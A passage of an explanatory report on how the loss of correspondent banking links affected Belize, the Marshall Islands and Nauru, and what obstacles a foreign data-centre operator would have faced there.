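Customers also moved to banks that still had correspondents, one of which reportedly doubled its volume of wire transfers. But most of the country's export earnings went to the banks that had lost their dollar accounts. Those banks could hardly use their foreign currency, but they hoped to find new correspondents and were reluctant to sell it to competitors, so the banks with working accounts ran short. One company had obtained 70 per cent of its foreign currency from a bank that lost its correspondents, and its other banks could not make up the difference. In October 2016 the central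 bank made banks with a surplus pass on the equivalent of US$30 million to those that were short.

Some businesses paid by credit card, because every bank could still settle card transactions through the card networks. Banks offered card limits of up to US$50,000, and card payments abroad rose by 18.7 per cent in 2016. Other importers bought dollars informally at 2.07 to 2.10 Belize dollars each. The official rate was 2.00, or about 2.04 after tax and charges, so these importers paid 1.5 to 3 per cent more than they would have at a bank.

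The largest bank did not find a lasting replacement until October 2016, when a small Puerto Rican bank accepted it. It had approached about 250 banks, mostly in the United States. In December it also became a customer of a British bank that had taken on two other Belizean banks in September. The British bank passed their payments to a large American bank and inspected the Belizean banks to reassure the Americans. Okwuokei and colleagues report that one of the new arrangements cost the largest bank US$140,000 a year, and that the bank could handle only six to eight wires a day. It had previously sent nearly 30 each working day.

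Vasquez interviewed bankers, importers, exporters and money-transfer companies in September 2016, close to the worst of the disruption. The table combines the changes they reported with the IMF's figures for the largest bank.

| | Before the closures | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for a wire, largest bank | US$100 | US$300 |
| Fee for a wire, charged to credit unions | US$15 | US$88–100 |
| Private payment sent through the central bank | 1–2 days | Up to 2 weeks |
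| Payment to a foreign supplier, chamber of commerce survey | About 3 days | At least a week |
| Clearing a credit union's US dollar cheque | About 2 weeks | 3–4 months |

The delays did more damage than the fees, which were small compared with most business payments. Some suppliers stopped giving importers credit, so the importers had to pay in advance. In one case, a foreign bank deducted a larger fee than expected, which left the payment less than US$100 short, and the supplier held up the shipment.

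Some customers could not make payments at all because their banks had dropped them to satisfy correspondents. After a correspondent of 30 years gave it notice, the largest bank closed the accounts of all money-transfer businesses, casinos and companies in the commercial free zone, a duty-free trading area. Other banks refused wires for credit union members, stopped paying foreign suppliers for cigarettes going to the free zone, and closed the accounts of most offshore companies. Banks did not need evidence against an individual customer to do this, and one closed a money-transfer agent's main account only because of the business it was in.

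The worst had passed by 2017. Payments through correspondents rose to US$4.5 billion that year from $4.3 billion in 2016, and by 2018 one domestic bank's wire fee had fallen to between $30 and $40. But the new links were weaker than the old ones. Between mid-2015 and the end of 2017, the number of very large correspondents serving Belize fell from five to two, while the number of small banks and payment companies rose from 10 to 17. Two of the small ones handled about half of all dollar payments. Some had thinner capital than the Belizean banks they served, and the payment companies had no capital requirements. The offshore banks were still losing accounts, and one lost its largest correspondent late in 2017. The IMF's figures end there, so they don't show whether the replacements lasted into 2025 and 2026.

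### How badly the economy suffered

The most alarming figures for Belize are forecasts. In 2016 the IMF's economists estimated that GDP could fall 5 to 6 percentage points below its expected level each year until 2021 if only 30 per cent of the affected payments found another route. If 90 per cent did, the loss would be about one point. Chow and El Khoury cite a United Nations study that put the possible loss at 1 to 4.5 points.

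In its model, the IMF assumed much of the damage it predicted. If an exporter's bank could process only 30 per cent of its payments, the IMF assumed the exporter would sell only 30 per cent as much. It then converted lost trade and lending into lost GDP using ratios from studies of other countries, including Tunisia, South Korea and Kenya. The result depends mostly on how many payments could be rerouted, which nobody knew in June 2016.

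The actual figures for 2016 are much milder. The domestic banks' foreign-currency receipts fell by 4 per cent and their payments abroad by 2.4 per cent. Even these declines may overstate the effect, since exports were already falling in early 2016. Okwuokei and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the macroeconomic impact had been limited so far. In 2018, Chow and El Khoury called the effect on the economy significant, but most of their evidence concerns costs and delays. They also found that each extra dollar arriving at a bank was associated with about 17 cents more lending. That estimate is based on eight banks, is only weakly statistically significant, and does not show that the money caused the lending.

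Some customers suffered a much larger shock than the averages show. At one domestic bank, receipts from abroad fell by 31.5 per cent and payments by 29.7 per cent, mainly because it could not send wires. Vasquez heard of small growers who fell behind on their loans because payment for their crops arrived late. Deposits of US dollar cheques, mostly remittances, dropped from about $2 million a month to $1 million. That drop would come to $12 million a year, against average remittances of $76 million. But a credit union said that people were switching to money-transfer companies, so the recipients probably still got much of the money, at a higher cost.

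Belize was an extreme case even in a badly affected region. An association of banking supervisors in the Americas surveyed its members in August 2015, and two thirds of Caribbean respondents reported de-risking, compared with 56 per cent of those in Latin America. By about May 2016, at least 16 banks in the Bahamas, Barbados, Belize, Jamaica and the Eastern Caribbean had lost correspondents. The five Belizean banks in the IMF's first count held about 60 per cent of the country's banking assets, whereas the five institutions in the Bahamas that had lost at least one correspondent held 19 per cent of banking assets there.

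### What happens to firms that trade

Research on emerging Europe gives a better measure of the harm to individual businesses. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) covers exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey from 2011 to 2020. The researchers asked 23 banks when they had lost correspondents, located the banks' branches, and identified exporters in the same towns. They paired each exporter in an affected town with a similar one, in the same country and industry, in a town where no bank had yet lost a correspondent. The matched sample had 23,751 firms in 706 towns and cities. The two groups' exports had followed similar paths before the banks lost correspondents. Afterwards, firms in the affected towns exported less and were more likely to stop exporting altogether. They made up only part of the loss by selling more at home, and eventually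 cut jobs.

A later version links each firm to its main bank, which shows more directly who lost access. Borchert and De Haas summarise its results in IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024). When a firm's main bank lost a correspondent, the chance that the firm kept exporting fell by 5.2 percentage points in the short term and by 19.8 points after four years. By then, affected firms' export revenues were 57 per cent lower than those of similar firms. Small and young firms suffered most, as did customers of banks that started with few correspondents. *Broken Relationships*, the version by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies*, adds that some firms closed and that the losses show up in countries' exports of particular products.

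These effects are much larger than anything in Belize's national figures. One reason may be that Belize's biggest exporters depended less on local banks. Sugar exporters sold their foreign earnings directly to the central bank. Another major exporter kept its dollars in accounts abroad and told Vasquez that the closures had not directly affected it. Most of Belize's banks also found some replacement for their lost links within about a year, whereas the European losses grew over four years.

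The study's other finding is more relevant to an importer of computers. Across 17 European countries, import growth fell by 24 percentage points more after June 2014 in those that lost many correspondents than in those that lost few or none. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of firms because the countries may have differed in other ways. Borchert and colleagues also acknowledge that their industry-level estimates are less reliable.

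### What a computing company would have met in 2016

A foreign company that came to Belize in 2016 to build a data centre, and wanted to buy US$20 million of computers through a local bank, would first have needed an account. Banks were asking even long-standing customers to prove where their money came from, and closed the accounts of some whose bookkeeping was too poor to show it. A new company with foreign owners and no trading history would have been harder to check, and one owned by a Belizean offshore company would probably have been turned away.

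The government's incentives could have made this worse. Companies in the free zones were exempt from tax and exchange controls, which would have appealed to an importer of expensive equipment. But the largest bank had closed the accounts of companies in the commercial free zone, and the only domestic bank still serving the zone restricted those companies' dollar deposits. Outside the zones, the company would have needed the central bank's permission to pay a supplier in advance or to bring in foreign investment.

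The payment might then have exceeded a monthly limit on wires. One domestic bank had two correspondents that capped its wires at US$13 million and $37 million a month. A transfer of $20 million would have exceeded the first limit and used more than half of the second. Splitting it into smaller payments might have looked suspicious, since suppliers' banks were already questioning Belizean importers who paid in advance in round sums that did not match an invoice. Vasquez describes a real business whose new project was at risk because it could not get enough foreign currency or receive its imported goods on time.

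A central bank rule protected fuel imports but not computer imports. Since December 2014, it had required every bank to sell foreign currency to the designated fuel importer, in proportion to the bank's share of the banking system's foreign assets.

Paying the manufacturer from an account abroad would have avoided most of these obstacles, leaving only the money for wages and electricity to come through a local bank. If that money came to $2 million a month, it would have used 4 per cent of the capped bank's $50 million limit, assuming the limit covered incoming wires. A correspondent bank could easily have accepted that amount if it was willing to let the local bank serve the company at all.

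## The Marshall Islands, 2018 to 2026: digital ventures with one correspondent left

The Marshall Islands is a Pacific state of about 45,000 people that uses the US dollar. Between 2018 and 2026 its government planned or launched four unusual digital ventures, although its main local bank had only one American correspondent. Unlike Nauru in 1999, the country had years of warning, as the IMF told it repeatedly from 2018 that it could lose its last domestic correspondent relationship because of such ventures. That relationship still existed in late 2025.

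### Three banks and one American account

Kazarian and Wytenburg's *Operationalizing A New Monetary Authority* (2026) lists three banks operating in the country: the Bank of Guam, the Bank of Marshall Islands and Pacific Regional Bank. The Bank of Guam is an American bank with one branch in the country, in Majuro. It makes dollar payments without a correspondent because it has its own routing numbers, the codes that identify a bank in the American payment system. Of the two local banks, only the Bank of Marshall Islands has an account with an American bank, according to the IMF's *Republic of the Marshall Islands 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025).

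The Bank of Marshall Islands nearly lost its last correspondent account because of a French bank's offences. *Republic of the Marshall Islands Selected Issues*, an IMF paper (Hunter, Schwarz and Pampolina, 2018), gives the history. Two other correspondents had left in 2007, leaving only First Hawaiian Bank, a subsidiary of BNP Paribas. In June 2014 American regulators fined BNP Paribas US$8.9 billion for breaking sanctions. As part of the settlement, BNP Paribas and its subsidiaries accepted a two-year ban on clearing dollars for other banks. BNP Paribas told First Hawaiian to drop all its foreign respondents, and in October First Hawaiian told the Bank of Marshall Islands that its account would close at the end of the year.

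US government agencies then intervened. The United States has a military base on Kwajalein Atoll and supports the Marshallese government under a treaty, the Compact of Free Association. BNP Paribas agreed to a temporary exemption that let the account stay open until the Bank of Marshall Islands found another correspondent. The Marshallese bank had to report on its progress every quarter, and BNP Paribas and First Hawaiian kept the right to close the account if payments broke American rules or did not fit the account's purpose.

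Four years later the bank was still looking for another correspondent. Other American banks had turned it down because they were worried about risk management in the country and about costs and profits. It was also taking legal advice on opening a clearing facility in Hawaii, which would have given it direct access to the American payment system but needed approval from several US authorities.

This table, based mainly on Hunter and colleagues' findings, shows who would have lost what if First Hawaiian had closed the account in 2018.

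| Who | What depended on the account | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Marshallese workers at the Kwajalein base | Wages, which they cashed or deposited at the Bank of Marshall Islands' local branch | Poor: the Bank of Guam had no branch there, and the American bank on the base could not serve Marshallese citizens |
| Recipients of American grants | Some of the grants, which averaged $36 million a year | The Bank of Guam |
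| Importers | Dollar payments to foreign suppliers | The Bank of Guam, for those who could use its Majuro branch |
| Families receiving remittances | MoneyGram transfers through the Bank of Marshall Islands | Western Union, although it also relied partly on local banks' foreign links |
| Owners of foreign ships and companies registered in the country | Almost nothing | Their own banks abroad |

Correspondents were wary of the country partly because of the shipowners and foreign companies in the last row. As many as 30,000 foreign-owned companies had registered there by 2010, and more than 4,400 ships had by June 2018. The government expected $7.5 million from the ship registry in the 2018 fiscal year, or 3.3 per cent of GDP. Few of these companies dealt with local banks, and the Bank of Marshall Islands refused them as customers. But the company registry did not reliably record who owned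 them, which hurt the country's reputation and so increased the risk for the bank's ordinary customers.

A data haven could divide the gains and losses in the same way. The government would collect a licence fee, and the operator could probably pay for local electricity through the Bank of Guam. Workers on Kwajalein would bear much of the loss if First Hawaiian left because of the data haven.

### A national cryptocurrency

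In February 2018 the Marshallese parliament passed a law to create the Sovereign, or SOV, a cryptocurrency that would be legal tender alongside the dollar. Transfers would be recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. According to CoinDesk's *IMF Advises Against Crypto as Legal Tender in Marshall Islands Report* (2018), one purpose was to counter the growing risk that the country would lose its connection to the global financial system.

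The main purpose of SOV was to raise money, because the government expected American grants to shrink after 2023. A foreign start-up with little experience of finance would develop the software, pay for the launch and receive half of the first 24 million units. The government would sell 6 million of its 12 million units to the public, then put the proceeds and the unsold units into trust funds. The supply would grow by 4 per cent a year, or 960,000 units in the first year. The currency's main distinction was that people could pay Marshallese taxes with it. Nobody promised to exchange it for dollars, so the government's income depended on whether foreigners wanted it.

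The IMF's economists feared that criminals would use SOV to launder money and that First Hawaiian would respond by closing the account. Suppose a drug dealer bought SOV on an exchange in one country and sent it to an accomplice, who sold it for dollars on an exchange in another. If the accomplice then moved the dollars through the Bank of Marshall Islands, First Hawaiian would be handling drug money that it could not trace to the dealer.

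The law was supposed to prevent this by requiring every user to pass an identity check, with the encrypted result stored on the blockchain. But it did not define a user or specify who would do the checks, and Marshallese officials had no clear way to ensure that exchanges abroad followed the rules. Parliament had also passed the law before anyone assessed the laundering risk. Hunter and colleagues thought SOV might affect how the Bank of Guam's head office judged the country, which would have put the main alternative to First Hawaiian at risk too.

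The government answered that it would issue SOV only once the currency met the FATF's standards and the US government had approved its use in the American financial system. It never issued any, and parliament repealed the law in August 2025, two years after the IMF (2023) had encouraged repeal.

### A digital zone and a registry for software-run companies

The proposed digital economic zone on Rongelap came closer to being a data haven, because it would have set aside territory for digital business. Rongelap is a sparsely populated atoll that was contaminated by fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Special zones usually earn money from the fees and rents that companies pay in return for lower taxes or lighter rules.

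In 2021 the IMF's directors warned that the zone could create financial risks that a country with so few supervisors would struggle to manage. They considered better oversight of offshore business critical to the country's correspondent relationships. Supervision was already weak in 2018, when some bankers in Majuro said the last official inspection had been several years earlier. In 2023 the directors encouraged the government to withdraw the bill. The zone does not seem to have opened, and the IMF did not include it among the risks it listed in 2025.

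The government did go ahead with a registry for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are run partly by software rules stored on a blockchain and often have members in many countries. Under a law passed in November 2022, a DAO can register as a Marshallese limited liability company, which allows it to sign contracts and own property. The government presumably hoped to earn registration fees, as it already did from ships and ordinary companies. The number of DAOs in operation rose from 142 in October 2024 to 196 in August 2025.

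A bank has to know who ultimately owns or controls a company, which is hard when its members may be anonymous and can change at any time. The law also registered DAOs as onshore companies, so the Bank of Marshall Islands' policy of refusing non-resident companies may not have covered them. IMF staff were especially concerned about this law, according to Central Banking's *IMF repeats warning on Marshall Islands’ fintech plans*.

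In 2023 the IMF recommended a moratorium on new DAO registrations until the government could oversee the sector properly. The government amended the law and issued regulations but kept registering DAOs. Assessors from the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering visited in October 2023, and in their 2024 evaluation they reported a raised risk of cross-border laundering through both the DAO sector and the older company registry. First Hawaiian's compliance staff would probably read that evaluation when they reviewed the account.

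### A digital bond backed by American debt

The government's newest venture, USDM1, is a digital bond that works much like a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to keep a fixed value. The IMF described the plan in 2025:

1. A buyer pays in dollars or an approved stablecoin and receives the same value in USDM1.
2. An American trust invests the money in short-term US Treasury bills, which serve as collateral.
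3. The buyer earns interest in extra units of USDM1. The rate is the yield on Treasury bills minus administrative costs and a margin for the government.
4. The buyer can redeem the units for dollars, less a fee, or transfer them to someone else.

The government's income comes from its margin. MIBOND Global, the American company it hired to run the scheme, projected $8.5 million a year if Treasury bills yielded about 5 per cent and USDM1 had 1 per cent of the world stablecoin market. At a margin of one percentage point, which the IMF gives as an example, the government would need $850 million of USDM1 in circulation to earn that much, nearly three times the country's GDP. It planned to start with a limit of about $100,000, which would earn it $1,000 a year. The projected yield was also unusually high. One-month Treasury bills had averaged 1.54 per cent over the previous 20 years, which would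 leave holders about half a per cent after the government's margin and before costs.

The other purpose was to get money to remote islands. Since November 2025, the government has paid every resident citizen a quarterly basic income called Enra. Finance Minister David Paul also wanted the state company that buys copra (dried coconut) to stop shipping hundreds of thousands of dollars in cash, according to the Marshall Islands Journal's *USDM1 digital money promoted*. The newspaper reported in early 2026 that USDM1 paid 1.73 per cent interest, more than most savings accounts, but the IMF had found that the Bank of Marshall Islands paid 2 per cent on savings.

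USDM1 started very small. Bryan Edejer, who runs the Marshallese social security administration, said that none of the first Enra payment went to digital wallets. For the second, in March 2026, he expected to serve about 100 wallet users out of 37,000 recipients, Island Times (2026) reported. At roughly $175 each, their payments would total about $17,500. The American-funded trust that finances Enra allows only bank deposits and paper cheques, so wallet users had to get a cheque and have it converted into USDM1. The promoters were still testing a way to exchange USDM1 for cash, and only a few local businesses were trying it out.

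The government kept promoting USDM1. *Marshall Islands digital money gets FEMM exposure* (Dandan, 2026) reported that Pacific finance ministers were to try it at a night market in Majuro in June. FinWave Japan's *マーシャル諸島、利付の米国債担保オンチェーン国債USDM1のSEC登録が有効と発表* (2026) reported that on 2 December 2026 the government announced that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had declared the bond's registration effective. The Bank of Guam, which USDM1's promoters had still been trying to persuade in January, now accepted USDM1. Registration was also required to sell the bond to ordinary American investors, so the government can now attempt the kind of global launch that the IMF had urged it to abandon.

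### The IMF's objections and the government's reply

In 2025 the IMF concluded that the risks of launching USDM1 globally outweighed the likely gains. Nobody had studied in depth how criminals might misuse it or who would buy it. Marshallese officials lacked the skills and tools to supervise the companies involved or analyse suspicious transfers. The government relied on American contractors for monitoring and training. The IMF warned that this added to the risk of losing the correspondent relationship. It rated a withdrawal as medium in likelihood and high in impact, and named the 2024 money-laundering evaluation and problems with USDM1 as possible causes.

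Wide use of USDM1 could also weaken the correspondent link. The IMF pointed out that residents might move their deposits out of local banks and into USDM1. The Bank of Marshall Islands would then send fewer payments through First Hawaiian, which would make the account less profitable.

The government considered the risks "manageable" and had no intention of halting the project. It argued that Treasury bills fully backed USDM1 and that American experts had helped it prepare. This backing addresses only one of the IMF's objections, because it protects holders against losing their money but does not help a correspondent identify them. In a later statement, the government said that USDM1 complied with customer identification and anti-money-laundering rules. It described its correspondent relationship as "stable, but fragile" and promised to carry out the reforms recommended in the 2024 evaluation.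 It also welcomed a World Bank project to support Pacific correspondent relationships.

There is a reasonable case for using USDM1 to pay people on remote islands. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that stablecoins seem unnecessary only to people in countries with well-developed banks. But USDM1 doesn't end the Marshall Islands' dependence on American finance. American institutions hold the Treasury bills, New York law governs the bond, and the Bank of Guam is an American bank. Data haven operators might use USDM1 to bring money to Majuro without First Hawaiian, but they would still need American institutions to turn the units back into dollars.

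### Why the link survived

The Bank of Marshall Islands probably still had its American account in 2026, although the last direct confirmation is the IMF's report of October 2025. The IMF did not name the correspondent, which was presumably still First Hawaiian. Kazarian and Wytenburg met the bank's representatives in Majuro in March or April 2026, when the bank was operating normally enough to discuss a new national payment system. First Hawaiian Bank's *2026 Press Releases* (2026) do not mention a closure, but a bank would have little reason to announce closing one small account.

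If the account was still open, it had lasted more than eleven years after First Hawaiian's notice and about eight after the SOV law. Hunter and colleagues warned in 2018 of a risk of "imminent termination", which now looks too pessimistic. The account's survival is much weaker evidence against the IMF's later rating of medium likelihood. The account would have had a 48 per cent chance of surviving from 2018 to 2025 if the yearly chance of closure was 10 per cent, and an 8 per cent chance if it was 30 per cent. Seven years without a closure therefore make a very high risk unlikely, but are compatible with a moderate one.

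Most of the ventures also never became large enough to test the warnings. The government did not issue SOV, the Rongelap zone apparently never opened, and USDM1 reached only about 100 Enra recipients in March 2026. The DAO registry is the exception. The government ignored the advice to pause it, and the account stayed open for at least two more years. This suggests First Hawaiian could tolerate a small registry of unusual companies, especially if few of them banked locally. It is weak evidence of how the bank would have reacted to a national cryptocurrency used by criminals.

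It is hard to know how much the IMF held the projects back. Parliament repealed the SOV law after years of IMF criticism, but the government had also made the currency's launch depend on American approval. The American-funded trust's rules barred it from paying Enra directly in USDM1, and in March 2026 Paul was still waiting for an answer to a request to change them. The United States therefore limited two of the ventures without having to threaten the country's bank account.

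The best-documented reason the account has stayed open is American protection. In 2014 First Hawaiian had set a date for closing the account, but US agencies got that date lifted. They acted because of the Marshall Islands' strategic importance and the commitments in the Compact. US support continued after parliament passed the DAO law. More than a year later, in March 2024, a renewed Compact took effect that provides $2.3 billion over 20 years, 54 per cent more than the previous agreement.

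Few other small states could expect this kind of help. Nauru did not have an embassy in Washington when the FATF listed it. A Marshallese data haven might not get help either, because companies would probably come there to avoid rules made by the United States or its allies. American officials who once asked a bank to keep the account open would then have a reason to let the bank close it.

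## Nauru since 2023 and the publicly backed rescue of Pacific banking

On 14 November 2023, Bendigo Bank, the only bank in Nauru, gave notice that it planned to leave by December 2024. In a joint statement with the Nauruan government, Bendigo Bank (2023) said that it wanted to simplify its business and concentrate on Australia, and that Nauru was its only operation abroad. In 1999, four banks had cut off Nauru's dollar payments within three weeks of a newspaper story about its shell banks. Bendigo, by contrast, did not accuse Nauru of anything, gave more than a year's notice and offered to help with the handover.

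Bendigo held Nauruans' money in Australia, in Australian dollars, so its departure would take away both their local bank and their connection to the international banking system. Nauru's government had agreed in 2015 to underwrite the running costs of Bendigo's agency. If it was still doing so in 2023, Bendigo gave up a business that cost it little, which suggests that a subsidy may not be enough to keep a bank on a very small island.

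### Finding a replacement

The Australian government and the Asian Development Bank offered to help Nauru find another bank. The obvious candidates were ANZ and Westpac, two large Australian banks that already operated in the Pacific. But Westpac had pulled out of Nauru over money-laundering concerns soon after Bendigo arrived. Dziedzic, a foreign affairs reporter for the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, wrote in 2024 that Australian officials were pressing Australian banks to step in.

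The state-owned Bank of China then sent a large delegation to discuss Nauru's banking problem with President David Adeang. A source in Nauru told Dziedzic that the visitors wanted to open a branch, but the ABC could not confirm that they had made a firm offer. The following week Bendigo announced that it would stay until June 2025. It did not say when it had decided this, so the Chinese visit may not have caused the delay, but the visit made Australia's search more urgent.

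Commonwealth Bank, another of Australia's largest banks, eventually agreed to open a branch in Nauru. The Australian Prime Minister's media release *Nauru-Australia Treaty* announced this on 9 December 2024, the day the two countries signed a treaty covering banking, budget support and security. The branch officially opened on 18 August 2025, 21 months after Bendigo's notice. An Australian official had declined to tell Dziedzic whether the government would offer a subsidy, and neither the treaty nor the announcement mentions one for Commonwealth Bank.

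### What Nauru gave in return

Parliament of Australia's *National Interest Analysis* (2025), which sets out the Australian government's case for the treaty, records that negotiations followed a Nauruan proposal for a closer partnership. Australia offered A$100 million in budget support and A$40 million for policing and security, both over five years. The total is A$28 million a year, or about A$2,300 for each of Nauru's roughly 12,000 residents.

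The treaty's commitment on banking is weaker than the announcement suggested. The prime minister's office wrote that Australia "will ensure" access to banking. Article 3 of the *Nauru-Australia treaty*, published online by Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT), requires Australia to "support Nauru to sustain the existing level" of service. The article names no bank or amount of money, and it also requires Nauru to enforce its financial regulations better so that Australia can provide this support.

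Nauru's main concession is in Article 5. It must get Australia's agreement before it enters any arrangement with another "State or entity" on security, including cyber security and policing, or on critical infrastructure for banking and telecommunications. The treaty does not define "entity", but the word presumably covers companies as well as international organisations. For other critical infrastructure, such as ports, aviation and energy, Nauru only has to consult Australia. No third party may use any of this infrastructure for security purposes.

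The Strategist's *Friends to all*, an analysis from an Australian security think tank, concludes that Article 5 effectively gives Australia a veto. Giannini, in *China locked out of Nauru security in Australian pact*, likewise describes the deal as guaranteed banking in exchange for an effective veto. That description is too strong for energy and ports, but it is fair for security, banking and telecommunications, because Nauru would breach the treaty by going ahead without Australia's consent.

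Australia could not take Nauru to court over a breach of the treaty. A joint committee would have to meet within two weeks of a complaint, and if the two governments had not settled the matter within six months, either could suspend any of its obligations. Australia could therefore stop supporting Nauru's banking over a dispute about something else, such as a telecommunications contract. Nauru could also leave the treaty with 12 months' notice.

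The treaty takes effect only when both governments confirm that they have completed their domestic procedures, but Commonwealth Bank opened its branch without waiting for this. Nauru ratified the treaty in February 2025, according to Giannini's *Australia in the dark over Nauru-China development deal*, but Australia had not done so by August. In September, Parliament of Australia's *Report 227* (2025) recommended that Australia ratify it. It is unclear whether Australia has since completed the process.

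Australia also invoked Article 5 before ratifying the treaty. In August 2025, the week before the branch opened, Nauru's government announced that it had signed an investment proposal worth about A$1 billion with the "China Rural Revitalisation and Development Corporation". The plan included renewable energy, phosphate, fisheries and marine infrastructure. Dziedzic, Zhao and Hodge (2025), in *Mysterious Chinese billion-dollar proposed deal in Nauru sparks concern in Canberra*, found no evidence that the company existed. Pat Conroy, Australia's Pacific minister, said officials were asking Nauru whether the proposal came under Article 5. An expert at the Australian National University thought the investment highly unlikely to happen and suspected the announcement was meant to impress voters before an election. The episode shows that Australia would quickly ask questions about a large foreign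 project, but it is weak evidence of whether Australia would block one.

### A foreign-run data centre under the treaty

Article 5 does not mention data centres or computing. Whether Nauru needed Australia's consent for a data centre would depend on what the project involved. The following table covers the main parts of a hypothetical site.

| Part of the project | What Nauru would have to do |
|---|---|
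| A new foreign bank to handle the payments | Get Australia's agreement |
| A new undersea cable, or a foreign company's role in running the existing one | Get Australia's agreement |
| An arrangement with the operator on cyber security | Get Australia's agreement |
| A power station or port works that count as critical infrastructure | Consult Australia |
| Use of the cable or power station for a foreign military's computing | Refuse |
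| The building, the computers and the licence to operate | Nothing, unless Australia could show that they fell under security or telecommunications |

The last row is the most open to dispute. Australia would struggle to claim a say over an ordinary data centre that stored business records, but it would have a much better case if the site ran powerful AI systems that no other government could inspect, because these could be used for cyberattacks. Nauru could reply that a private company's computers are not part of the state's critical infrastructure. There is no court to settle the question, so the outcome would depend on how much Nauru wanted the project and how much it needed Australian help.

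An operator could keep the project away from most of the listed sectors by using satellite links, running its own generators and paying its suppliers from an account abroad. It would still need permission from Nauru's government, which would have to weigh the licence fees against A$28 million a year and the island's only bank. Using the undersea cable would involve Australia more directly. The East Micronesia Cable landed in Nauru in August 2025. DFAT's *Opening of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia’s presence in Nauru* (2025), a minister's speech, presents Nauru's cable as part of Australia's investment in the region.

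Australia might not need the treaty to hinder an operator. The company would probably want a local account for wages and other bills, and Commonwealth Bank could refuse to open one. The bank is Australian and supervised in Australia, and it has its own reasons to avoid a customer that came to Nauru to escape other countries' rules. A refusal would not affect any other customer's payments.

### The World Bank's standby service

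The Pacific Strengthening Correspondent Banking Relationships Project, which the World Bank designed in 2024, extends public rescue to a group of eight countries: Fiji, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Samoa, Solomon Islands, Tonga, Tuvalu and Vanuatu. It was to cost US$77 million, with $68 million in grants and $9 million in loans. An earlier version of the plan, the World Bank's *Pacific Finance for Growth Project* (2023), included Nauru, but the final version did not. Nauru's president nevertheless opened the project's office in November 2025.

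The Pacific Islands Forum, which runs the project, reports a lower total for 2025 of $68 million for seven countries. Solomon Islands' share probably accounts for most of the difference, as the Forum still described the country as expected to join. The World Bank had already announced Solomon Islands' entry in June 2025, and Fiji Sun's *Pacific leaders move to protect international banking links* counted it among eight members a year later. Papua New Guinea is expected to follow. The project took effect in April 2025 and runs until 2030.

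Its main purpose is to have a correspondent ready before a country needs one. The design works like this:

1. The project hires a bank or other financial institution as a standby provider. The provider examines island banks in advance and decides which would qualify.
2. A country loses its last correspondent relationship in an important currency, such as the US dollar, or learns that it is about to.
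3. The provider signs a contract with a qualifying bank at short notice and starts making its foreign payments. The project pays for the service.
4. The island bank and the authorities look for a correspondent that will serve the country commercially. The standby service is supposed to end once they have a lasting solution.

This would cover the six to nine months that a bank typically needs to find a new correspondent. It would not make the country's business more profitable, so a bank might still have no offers when that period ended. The World Bank's longer-term answer is a Pacific Payments Mechanism, which would combine several countries' payments to give a correspondent more volume. So far it is only the subject of a feasibility study. Fourteen firms expressed interest in carrying out the study, and the Forum invited five to submit full proposals.

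The number of banks the standby service could help depends on what triggers it. Under the World Bank's design, a country must lose its last correspondent in a currency. Belize's largest bank would not have qualified in 2016, even though it went four months without any correspondent, because other Belizean banks still had dollar accounts. The Forum's 2025 report describes a looser test, under which a financial institution might qualify by losing one of its own relationships in a key currency. The Bank of Marshall Islands, which holds its country's last American correspondent account, would presumably pass either test if it lost that account.

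A bank must also meet anti-money-laundering standards. To help judge this, the World Bank is developing a "resilience index" that scores a country's correspondent links from 0, for none, to 10, for excellent coverage in the main currencies. The provider would use the index when deciding which institutions qualify, then monitor those it accepted and help them improve their controls. Like any other correspondent, the provider might reject a bank that served a data haven, or make it drop that client.

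The project also tries to fix weaknesses in the countries' laws and supervision. By December 2025, the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering and the World Bank had drafted an action plan for each participating country that identified gaps in how banks check customers and how officials supervise banks. The Forum hired a specialist to organise the help and planned to start the most urgent work in the first half of 2026.

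### Progress by late 2026

The standby service was not ready by the middle of 2026. The Forum had invited bids in June 2025 and received four, three of which went forward to negotiations. It expected to sign a contract around June 2026, but the choice of provider was still on the agenda when the project's steering committee met in Majuro that month. The Pacific Islands News Association reported that officials overseeing the wider effort discussed correspondent banking providers again on 24 July. Its report does not mention a signed contract, so the June target was probably missed. It is unclear whether the Forum signed one between August and December.

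The rest of the project had also started slowly. By the end of 2025 it had used only about $400,000, or 0.6 per cent of its money. It had aimed to have the standby arrangements in place that year and to have half of the countries' financial institutions reporting on their correspondent links in a standard format, but none were doing so. Of the four countries testing the data collection, only Samoa had submitted its figures. The Forum blamed the April start and the time needed to hire staff and set up an office, which is plausible for the first year. But if a country had lost its last dollar correspondent in mid-2026, it would probably still have had to find a replacement in the usual way.

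### Australia's guarantee for ANZ

In early 2025, Australia separately agreed to support ANZ, which already operated in the Pacific, by guaranteeing up to A$2 billion of its business there for ten years, while ANZ committed to staying in nine countries, not including Nauru. Australia will pay only if ANZ suffers losses that the guarantee covers, so the cost to taxpayers could be far below A$2 billion.

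The guarantee may help ordinary payments more than its terms suggest, because ANZ's island customers can use the foreign links of a large Australian group. In the Caribbean, such foreign-owned banks kept their links while local banks lost theirs. But ANZ still has to screen payments and can turn customers away. Australia has also committed A$10.7 million over two years to improving Pacific banking, including electronic systems for identifying customers. These systems could lower the fixed compliance costs that make small accounts unprofitable.

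### Protection and pressure

These measures make it much less likely that a Pacific state will lose all its banking links. Governments have now stepped in twice when a country was close to losing them. American agencies helped the Marshall Islands keep its account in 2014, and Australia found Nauru a new bank a decade later. According to the Australian Treasury's *Pacific Banking Forum Outcomes Statement*, Australia and the United States committed at the July 2024 forum to tackling the loss of correspondent banks across the region. But in both rescues a large ally had a strong strategic interest in the country. Belize found replacement banks largely through the market, and a Caribbean state could not use the Pacific project.

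The same support gives its sponsors leverage. Nauru's only bank comes from the country that also supplies its budget support, and Article 5 links that help to a say in Nauru's other relationships. The World Bank project spreads this influence more widely, because a regional body runs it and several governments contribute. The World Bank's *Solomon Islands Joins Regional Initiative to Safeguard Financial Lifelines* (2025) names Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Britain and the United States as supporters. The project's published conditions concern money laundering and the loss of correspondent banks, and do not give donors a veto over a member's foreign partners.

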